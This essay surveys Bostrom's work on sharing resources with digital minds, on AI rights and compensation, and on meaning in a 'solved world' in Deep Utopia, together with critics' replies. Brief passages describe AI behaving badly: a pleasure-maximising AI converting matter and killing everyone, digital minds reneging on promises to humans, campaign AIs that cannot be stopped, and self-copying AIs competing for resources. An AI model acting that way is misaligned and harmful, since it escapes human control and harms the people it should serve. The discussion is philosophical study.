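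Suppose a country of ten million people divided a fixed fund equally among its residents. If digital minds became residents and copied themselves until there were a billion of them, each share would fall to about a hundredth of its former size, which might support a digital mind but not a human. If the government tried to give equal benefits instead of equal payments, it would fund a year of life for a digital mind before a day for a human. Humans could not vote for something better, because digital minds would have 99% of the votes. Higher taxes would help only until the next round of copying. To keep both the income and the vote, the country would have to restrict copying or favour humans over digital minds with equal moral status and greater need.

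Mathers replies that fairness doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits, and few people think this discriminates against those who don't qualify. If humans cost more to keep alive, paying them a larger income could be fair in the same way. This answers the charge of discrimination but doesn't make the fund bigger.

Shulman and Bostrom propose asking what rules we would accept if humans could reproduce as quickly as digital minds. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by feeding garden waste into a machine, governments would surely restrict it. Parents might have to deposit enough money to support each child, and someone who duplicated herself might have to share her vote with her duplicates. If such rules would be fair to humans, similar ones could be fair to digital minds. This reasoning works well for limits on future copying, but less well for copies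 that already exist, since a mind given a thousandth of a vote did not choose to be one of a thousand copies.

Another option is not to create super-beneficiaries. According to Shulman and Bostrom, Nicholas Agar argued in 2010 that humans have moral reason to oppose creating posthumans with greater status, power or capacity for well-being, because such beings would have the dominant claim to scarce resources. A person-affecting view supports his position, since it gives no reason to create happy beings for their own sake. Shulman and Bostrom answer that a strict version of that view would also give us no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. Mathers points out that someone can think creating happy people is neutral without holding the strict version.

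Mathers's point seems correct, so the climate example does not refute Agar. Shulman and Bostrom's argument from uncertainty is better. If creating good lives is valuable, refusing to create super-beneficiaries might waste most of the future's potential value. If it isn't, giving them everything would sacrifice humans for nothing. Shulman and Bostrom think someone unsure about this should probably create super-beneficiaries but keep some resources for existing people. Agar's argument also depends on humans having to give up nearly everything they need, so it would lose most of its force if a small share of resources were enough for them.

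### The 99.99% compromise

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. The first gives all resources to humans, the second gives all resources to super-beneficiaries, and the third gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For a utilitarian who adds up everyone's well-being, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as the second. They suggest that the third policy may also be more than 90% as good as the first for ordinary human purposes, because digital minds would make the economy much larger.

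Both sides therefore have reason to compromise. If losing were worth nothing to either side, the utilitarian should prefer the third policy to any gamble with less than a 99.99% chance of achieving the second. Someone who cared only about humans should prefer it to any gamble with less than a 90% chance of achieving the first. The compromise also protects people who are unsure which side is right.

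Mathers complains that nobody has explained the 90% figure. It depends on how quickly the benefit of extra resources declines. Suppose every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount to human welfare. Cutting the human share from everything to 0.01% would then remove the gain from four tenfold increases. Humans would keep 90% of the total gain only if the whole economy had grown by at least forty tenfold increases, to 10^40 times their starting point. If human welfare levels off sooner, a far smaller economy would be enough. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, says that people would much rather be certain of one galaxy than have a 1% chance of a hundred. This suggests that extra galaxies add less and less, but not how much less. It is also in tension with *Astronomical Waste*, where Bostrom thought that technology might create new ways to improve human lives by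 using large amounts of resources.

Bostrom had suggested a similar division in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence*. He imagines an AI that tries to do what is morally permissible and learns that only maximising pleasure is permissible. It might turn everything within reach into "hedonium", matter organised to compute pleasant experiences. This would kill everyone, since human brains are an inefficient source of pleasure. Bostrom would be inclined to keep the Milky Way for humans, animals and posthumans, and let the AI convert the other hundred billion galaxies.

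The Milky Way proposal resembles the later compromise in that one side gives up only a tiny share, which is enough to give the other a splendid future. The human share in the Milky Way proposal is about ten million times smaller than the tiny share in the compromise. But in 2014 Bostrom was describing how much he would withhold from what morality demands, and the hedonium was not a party to any bargain. The 2020 paper presents the split as a hedge and a deal between rival values, and does not cite the earlier passage.

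Bostrom claimed that keeping the Milky Way for humanity is consistent with "placing great weight on morality". Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, shares the preference for keeping it but disagrees that it is consistent with that weight. He argues that the choice affects only this galaxy, since the others would be the same either way, and that keeping it might mean 10^24 thriving beings here instead of 10^45 even happier ones. He compares Bostrom's appeal to fractions to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive.

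Häggström's objection also applies to the 0.01% reserved for humans, which could support enormous numbers of digital minds. It seems decisive against a utilitarian who could simply choose to give digital minds everything. It has less force if humans might otherwise get everything, because giving them 0.01% then makes it nearly certain that digital minds get the other 99.99%.

Humans may secure a share of the future by bargaining and still have no moral claim to it. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, shows that such a claim is hard to justify if only well-being matters. Suppose the resources for one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times her well-being. Replacing her with them would yield a thousand times as much well-being from the same resources. Prioritarians give extra weight to the worse off, for instance by adding up the square roots of people's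 well-being, but even then the replacement is a hundred times better. The same reasoning applies to each remaining human until none are left. Hong proposes giving priority to worse-off groups as well as worse-off individuals. Many people would rather save the last polar bears than build a shopping mall, even if the mall added more well-being in total, and humanity could have a similar claim as a group. This would justify a human share, but only to people who already think that groups matter in this way.

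### Keeping the agreement

Digital minds would soon be more numerous and more capable than the humans they had promised to protect. Because they would run faster, they would also have more time to reconsider that promise. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, note that if wars and revolutions kept their historical frequency but happened at digital speed, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. In a society that ran a thousand times faster than ours, a once-a-century war would happen about every five weeks.

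One proposed safeguard is the "treaty bot", an AI that two parties build to enforce an agreement. The less sophisticated party might not notice a flaw that the other had hidden in it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less sophisticated party could design the bot and the other could inspect it, but humans might not be able to design one that was good enough.

In the earlier paper, Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the agreement and will design their successors to want the same. This may be the best hope for stability, but it means choosing digital minds' loyalties before they exist. Many would object if parents did this to their children through genetic engineering. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences. A programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, since there may be no natural default to leave alone. And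 a human child might have deeper wishes that conflict with the engineered ones, whereas designers could perhaps make a digital mind without that conflict.

The first difference means that someone must choose, but it doesn't make every choice acceptable. Parents have to bring up their children somehow, but they may not bring them up to be servants. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge in the *Propositions* that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard if someone has engineered it. The compromise is easier to defend than servitude because it leaves the digital minds with almost everything. It would have to be justified by how well their lives go, since their agreement proves little.

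The compromise must also fit two principles that Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed earlier. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of. The Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination applies the same rule to beings that differ only in how they came to exist. Mathers thinks the first principle is badly named, because someone who believes that only biological neurons can be conscious could accept it and still deny that digital minds have any interests.

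Neither principle requires equal shares, because beings of equal status can have different needs, and promises or special relationships can justify different treatment. But even a 0.01% share for humans would give each human more than the average digital mind if digital minds outnumbered humans by more than about 10,000 to one. Shulman and Bostrom compare the human share to the cost of protecting the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. The comparison works best for what humans need to live well. It is harder to defend luxury for a biological human while an emulation with the same thoughts and feelings gets less. Humans also cannot rely on a right to favour their own community, since a digital colleague may belong to it more fully than a human stranger on another continent.

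### Consent and compensation

In the *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman move from sharing resources to how individual minds should be treated. They say that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent. They also say that designers should make AIs that are likely to approve of having been created, but should avoid creating miserable minds even if those minds would approve.

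Bostrom and Shulman also think early AIs may deserve compensation. Developers might restrict a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with human interests, to protect the public, and a well-aligned AI might bring people enormous benefits. Either could have a claim to something in return. Storing copies of early systems would let people put safety first and compensate the AIs later. Bostrom and Shulman suggest spending perhaps 0.1% of an AI's running costs on this storage. They add that current training methods would be "extremely unethical if used on humans".

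The list repeats the 99.99% compromise but also considers larger minimum shares for humans. The firmest of these proposals is that everybody should have at least a fantastically good life, including the option of becoming posthuman. A more tentative one is that each person should have a quadrillionth of the accessible universe. The most tentative is that humanity should control a significant fraction of all resources, such as 10%, which is a thousand times humanity's share under the compromise.

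In an online commentary, Zack M. Davis objected that the *Propositions* treat AIs too much like people. He imagines a political campaign that trains AIs to win votes on social media and cannot stop them after the election. To such an AI, silence might be as terrible as suffocation is to a human. A right to free speech seems to Davis the wrong way to think about this, because the mistake was creating minds that wanted to keep campaigning. He also asks what a fully aligned AI would do with compensation if it wanted only what its makers wanted. He likes the idea of storing old AIs, and thinks a deal like the 99.99% split would be excellent for humans even if the other side only wanted paperclips, but that it would be difficult to make a deal that both sides know will hold.

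One of the two replied for both that the list was what remained of an abandoned book. He conceded that analogies with humans probably work poorly here, but thought that reasoning from first principles might go wrong just as often, so it was worth trying both. This defence of the method is reasonable, but it doesn't address Davis's example. Consent and rights protect beings from having their wishes overridden, but they offer less guidance to someone deciding what those wishes will be.

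Bostrom and Shulman described the list as tentative from the start and said they were not ready to endorse it "officially". In November 2025, Bostrom's website still listed the paper as forthcoming in the *Cambridge Journal of Law, Politics, and Art*, and the journal version does not seem to have appeared.

### Minds beyond Earth

Bostrom's unfinished manuscript *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* extends the question to minds that humans did not create. The "cosmic host" is whoever has the most influence over the cosmos as a whole, such as very advanced civilisations, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite and, if so, would contain infinitely many civilisations. The host's members may have norms, and he argues that we would have moral and prudential reasons to respect them. He therefore wants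 any superintelligence we build to be a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates with others and does not insist on human values no matter what.

Humans are the newcomers here, whereas in the earlier papers they decide how much to leave for newcomers. Bostrom compares them to a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment whose companions have all asked to keep the window open. She should respect their wishes even if she is strong enough to shut it. But unlike her companions, the cosmic host has not told us what it wants. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence could work out the host's norms better than we can, which is one of his reasons for thinking that the host may want us to build one.

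## Purpose and meaning when nothing needs doing

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that the hardest problems have been solved: superintelligence is safe, society is well governed, everybody has a share of the wealth, and humans have found a way to live with digital minds. He asks what people would do all day and what could give their lives meaning. He calls this "the problem of utopia", the one we will face after solving all the others (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, *Deep Utopia*).

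Bostrom sets the discussion inside a story. An older, fictional Bostrom lectures for a week, one chapter for each day, and three friends who have slipped in uninvited argue about the lectures afterwards at the public baths. The lecturer gives out handouts and assigns readings. One is a series of letters about Feodor, a fox who wants to make the world better and never gets very far. In another, a rich man leaves his fortune to his space heater. The trustees can't find anything a heater wants, so they add an AI to it, and it gradually becomes superintelligent. A character then asks whether the trustees should have let it stay a heater if it had asked to, which recalls the worry about whether Joe Bloggs would gain from turning into Haydn. A dean stops the last lecture before the lecturer can reveal the meaning of life. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*,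 mostly enjoyed this but thought the experiment only partly successful.

The solved world is a thought experiment, not a forecast. In *The path to utopia* (2024), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, Bostrom said that the book has no thesis to prove and that he isn't trying to sell utopia. He compares his method to a particle accelerator, which uses extreme conditions to reveal what things are made of. People who run, for example, get effort and fitness together, so they have never had to decide whether the effort is worth anything by itself. He also hopes that whoever eventually has to choose a future for humanity, perhaps in a government or an AI company, will read the book first. The Spectator's *What will we do when all our jobs are done for us?* (2024) quotes him describing his views as "complicated and uncertain and pluralistic-leaning, and not yet properly developed".

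### Five kinds of utopia

Smith, in *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, sets out the kinds of utopia that Bostrom distinguishes, from the most familiar to the most radical:

- **Governance and culture:** society has better laws and customs, whether feminist, Marxist or of some other kind.
- **Post-scarcity:** resources are abundant, but people still have to work to make use of them.
- **Post-work:** nobody needs a job, though people still have chores and projects of their own.
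- **Post-instrumental:** no practical purpose requires human effort, even keeping fit or having clean teeth.
- **Plastic:** people can reshape anything as they like, including their own bodies and minds.

A solved world has mature technology and a well-governed society, and it is at least post-instrumental, meaning that no practical problem needs human effort. Bostrom expects mature technology to make human nature malleable too. Even then, not every wish could come true. If two billionaires each want the world's longest yacht, one will be disappointed. But wanting more would not give either a reason to work, because AI could do any job better and more cheaply.

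A post-work utopia would leave the life of the posthuman in Bostrom's 2008 essay almost unchanged, because he mentions no job, but a post-instrumental one would threaten most of it. Early in her transformation she gives up four hours of television a day to play the saxophone in a jazz band and write her first novel, and she helps set up a local group that campaigns for political prisoners. At 170 she plays a new kind of game that combines virtual reality, dance and humour. She also works hard to help people who suffer misfortunes, and she belongs to a large voluntary organisation that reduces the suffering of wild animals.

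### Why losing jobs is the smaller problem

Around 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people a century later would hardly need to work. Bostrom estimates that we work perhaps 25% less than people did then. We have spent most of our extra wealth on consumption, much of it to keep up with the neighbours. He thinks a world without jobs need not be bad, since children and retired people already live without paid work, but it would need a culture that teaches people to enjoy conversation, nature, art and games. In Steven Levy's WIRED interview *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'* (2026), he compared giving up half of one's waking hours for a job one doesn't enjoy or believe in to a partial form of slavery.

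Lederman is less cheerful. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, he describes himself as filled with dread, having grown up in a family that valued hard work and achievement. Scripter (2026) notes in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* that a common response to such fears is that people can find the goods of work elsewhere, often in better activities. Bostrom's leisure culture is a response of this kind, and it works only as long as those other activities still have a point.

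Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy". In "deep redundancy", leisure activities lose their practical point as well. Someone who retires may take up running, study Italian or spend more time with her family. In a post-instrumental world, tiny robots could condition her body while she slept, a machine could put Italian into her brain, and an AI could look after the children better than she does.

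Learning is the easier of these cases to assess. In Johnathan Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom explains that to download a skill into someone's brain, a machine would have to read perhaps trillions of connections, work out what they encode, and change them without damaging old memories or altering the person's character too much. He thinks this would take a mature superintelligence, and that until then study remains the best method. Once the machine existed, studying Italian would be optional, like walking when there is a bus. Reading Dante would still be as rewarding as ever, so the student would lose only the need for the effort. Bostrom adds that ignorance could become scarce for people with very long lives, so they might save some of it for later instead of getting all the answers at once.

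Raising children is a harder case. Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* quotes Bostrom's suggestion that, with a perfect machine substitute available, you might be slightly harming your child "whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". Bostrom was more hopeful in the conversation with Bi, where he said that continuing an existing relationship has value in itself. If a robot secretly took a mother's place, the child might lose something without noticing, at least if truth in relationships matters.

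This seems right, but it gives parents a stronger reason to keep raising an older child themselves than to raise a newborn. A newborn has hardly any relationship with its parents to continue, and a baby raised by a machine from birth would bond with the machine. To defend becoming a parent in a solved world, Bostrom would need to claim either that a bond with a human is better for the child or that the parents' own wish for such a bond can justify leaving the child slightly worse off.

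### What could fill a life

The first of Bostrom's "five rings of defence" against futility is pleasure. He concedes that it is intellectually uninteresting, but he thinks it might be the most important of all, and that people who look down on it might change their minds if they tried what mature technology could offer. In a 2025 Coda Story interview, he returned to his image of Disneyland, which would still need the children even if machines ran the whole park. The woman in the 2008 essay already finds each day a joy, and she would keep that joy even if nothing needed doing.

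Next is what Bostrom calls experience texture, the content that goes with pleasure. People could delight in beauty, understanding the truth or admiring goodness, much as some religions imagine the blessed contemplating God. Reading Proust would therefore still have value, as would listening to music that is as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad Muzak.

Unlike the first two rings, the third involves doing things. It consists of activities worth doing for their own sake, such as watching birds, building sandcastles or playing in a band. These pleasures needn't wear out. Bostrom remarks that the supply of profound truths may be limited, but you can always make more tea, and your 162,330th cup, on your 200th birthday, may be as good as one you drank a century earlier.

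For people who also want something to aim at, Bostrom proposes artificial purpose. A golfer doesn't need the ball to be in the hole, and she could carry it there by hand. But she adopts the goal of getting it there with her clubs, and that restriction gives her something to do. In a solved world, people could likewise adopt goals that rule out asking an AI for help. The new game in the 2008 essay is a good example. The novel is another, if its author resolves to write every word herself, though she can no longer suppose that readers would otherwise lack good novels.

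Bostrom accepts that such purposes may seem fake. The fifth ring, ties to other people and to traditions, is meant to supply more natural ones. Suppose Anna wants Ben's wishes to come true, and Ben wants Anna to write a novel without help. Anna has a real reason to write it, and no machine can do it for her. Bostrom admits that the example is "a bit hokey" but thinks subtler versions are common. A tradition may require people to perform its rituals themselves, so sending robots would not keep it going. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, suggested that a wedding speech may disappoint the couple if an AI wrote it, however good it is.

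The wedding speech is a more convincing example than Anna's novel because the couple have a reason to want it from their friend. It expresses what the friend feels about them. If Ben wants the novel only to give Anna something to do, her purpose in writing it is almost as artificial as the purpose in playing golf. So the fifth ring depends on people having reasons to care who does a thing, other than wanting to keep one another busy.

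None of the rings preserves her campaign for political prisoners, because a well-governed world has no political prisoners. Her work to relieve animal suffering would also be unnecessary, since AI would do it better or would already have finished it. Nobody should regret that these causes no longer need her, but they were the parts of her life that did the most for others. At 170 she says that "things are getting better", which is possible only while something is still wrong. Part of the appeal of the 2008 picture therefore comes from living in an unsolved world.

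Bostrom also suggests, though only as a suspicion, that urgent needs may hide a great many "quiet values", such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape, much as the sun hides the stars by day. When the urgent needs are gone, he suggests, it would be appropriate to care about these values more than we do now. The idea is attractive, and it describes something many people notice on holiday or in retirement, but it would not replace the campaign with anything of similar importance.

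### Purpose and meaning

Bostrom distinguishes purpose from meaning. In the podcast he describes purpose as having something worthwhile to achieve that takes effort over time and draws on one's abilities. Golf could provide some purpose, but few people would call it the meaning of their lives. He thinks that people who name the meaning of their lives are declaring what they stand for and what they are ultimately trying to do.

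Much of Bostrom's discussion of meaning responds to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz. As Hammerton explains, Metz's theory requires a meaningful life to be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. Campaigning for prisoners would meet this requirement, but almost nothing would in a solved world, because machines would produce the value whether or not anyone helped. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates what is good, which would be easier in utopia than it is now.

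Bostrom's own theory is that meaning is an "encompassing transcendental purpose", roughly one that takes in a whole life and comes from beyond everyday concerns. A person could have such a purpose without producing anything good. "Purpose" has to mean something broader here than in the podcast, since a person can love what is good without having a task. Hammerton finds the theory worth considering but points out that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals. Whether life in utopia could be meaningful therefore depends on which theory is right, and Bostrom gives someone who agrees with Metz little reason to switch.

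Interestingness is separate from purpose, since a purposeful life can still be monotonous. If interest comes from novelty, nothing in later life may be as interesting as the toy xylophone you got when you turned one, and very long lives may run short of new things that matter. Bostrom answers that a life that had stopped growing could resemble a kaleidoscope, with endless new patterns inside fixed limits. Technology could also remove the feeling of boredom, but he thinks this would have an ethical downside, because our attitudes ought to match reality. Similarly, a drug could make a life feel meaningful without making it so.

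Fulfilment, in the ordinary sense of making full use of one's capacities, is in less danger. AI could design challenges that stretch even a posthuman mind. Bostrom's claims about these values differ in strength:

| Value | What happens to it in a solved world | How firmly Bostrom claims this |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Grows enormously | With confidence |
| Rich experience | Grows enormously | With confidence |
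| Fulfilment | Survives through designed challenges | As a good prospect |
| Artificial purpose | Survives, since people can always adopt goals | With confidence that it is possible, less that it is enough |
| Natural purpose | Shrinks, and comes mainly from other people and traditions | As likely, with few details |
| Interestingness | Novelty may run down, but variety need not | Tentatively |
| Meaning | Survives on his theory, shrinks on Metz's | As an open question |

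### Is it enough?

Hammerton's main complaint is that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these values against one another. Bostrom suggests that great pleasure and beauty might make up for a shortage of meaning, but we can't tell whether they would without some account of how much each matters. In the 2026 interview with Levy, Bostrom stressed that meaning is only one of several values in the book. A life can indeed lack meaning and still be good, but we would still need to know how good. Some comparisons don't require a theory, since nobody would keep childhood leukaemia to give doctors a purpose. It is harder to compare a comfortable world that has a few problems left with one that has none, and Bostrom doesn't settle in the book which is better.

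Hammerton also doubts that readers will see why such a remote problem deserves so many pages. Bostrom argues at the start of the book that civilisation may soon face large choices about its future and should prepare for them. Hammerton thinks this is an excellent point and that Bostrom should have returned to it.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, reads Bostrom's proposals as answers to people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating. Someone who objects to pure bliss can appreciate art, someone who wants a chance of failure can climb Everest, and someone who wants to make a difference can climb it because a friend has pledged to be sad if they don't. Alexander finds the pledge gimmicky and doubts that even sport would last. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could predict how much each weightlifter would lift. If athletes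 had robot bodies, the richest would buy the best one and win.

Bostrom could reasonably reply that artificial purpose lets players ban the forecasts and the better bodies, just as golfers ban carrying the ball. Alexander expects this would require intrusive policing and cause endless arguments about what is unfair. But players who stop enjoying a game can also change it. In Max Raskin's *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom recalls that he and his childhood friends invented a new game almost every day and changed the rules whenever that made it more fun. He thinks we might all become like children again, with help in inventing the games, though we would have to play them ourselves. Inventing and changing games works better among friends than in professional sport, where the result has to matter to strangers.

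Alexander is also sceptical about religion as a source of purpose. Minds far cleverer than ours might find out which religion, if any, is true, and worship would then lose its faith and mystery. Bostrom can reply that tradition would still give people a reason to keep some rituals. For example, a granddaughter, whatever she believes about God, can honour her grandmother's wish to be remembered. But this reply doesn't help people who pray because they need help.

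Alexander most likes a passing suggestion that there could be zones without utopia, where a climber who fell would really die. He asks what should happen if she changed her mind at the bottom of a crevasse. Such questions would still need political decisions, and he thinks politics might be a source of meaning that Bostrom neglects. If so, the woman in the 2008 essay might have something to campaign about after all. An AI could argue the case better than she could, but people might still insist on making the decision themselves.

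Alexander also wishes Bostrom had set some of his stories in utopia, and isn't sure he could write one himself. The lack of such stories is a gap in a book about whether life in utopia would satisfy us. But it isn't strong evidence that it wouldn't, because a good life may not need the trouble that stories depend on.

### Whose utopia?

In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that Bostrom asks what would appeal to people like himself, whom Hanson describes as leftist academics in rich Western societies. Bostrom says little about honour, conquest or having countless descendants, which mattered greatly in other cultures, and Hanson expects future values to be stranger still. Peter McCluskey, in *Book review: Deep Utopia* (2024), repeats the point and adds that some Eastern traditions discourage attachment to purpose. He considers this a stronger answer than Bostrom's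 main ones and wonders why Bostrom mentions it only briefly. Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, finds it odd that a founder of the transhumanist movement would fill a plastic utopia with recognisable humans.

Bostrom anticipates some of this. He says that utopia might require us to give up or rethink some of our values, and that our first reactions may only reflect our upbringing. In the podcast he brought up AI companions and wondered whether a generation that grew up with them would see the preference for human company as a hang-up. He could also say that people alive now have to start from the values they have, since they are the ones deciding what future to aim for. But if wanting a purpose is a product of present conditions, people in a plastic utopia could remove that desire. If purpose is good even for people who don't want it, removing the desire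 would hide the problem rather than solve it.

McCluskey also objects that Bostrom raises the danger of overpopulation but leaves it unresolved. If the population keeps growing, each person's share of resources eventually falls until life is no longer utopian. According to Smith, Bostrom holds that people would have to control population across national borders. Bostrom assumes good governance in the book, so he can take such control for granted, but McCluskey wants to know how uncomfortable the trade-offs would be.

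In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) doubts that a solved world would stay solved. Once one kind of advanced AI copies itself faster than its copies die out, its numbers grow exponentially, and even beings with no interest in reproducing have to compete with it for resources. Expanding into space at nearly the speed of light would only postpone the shortage. Someone who wanted to turn a mountain into candy, for example, would have to compete with ten thousand superintelligences that wanted to use it for something else. Schwitzgebel concludes that such a world would have plenty of difficult and important things to do.

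That may be true for the superintelligences. An ordinary human would be no more useful in their contest than in a peaceful utopia because, as Bostrom argues about the yachts, wanting more doesn't mean your own work can get it. Only people who had become posthuman enough to compete would recover a purpose, and they would give up the security that made the world a utopia.
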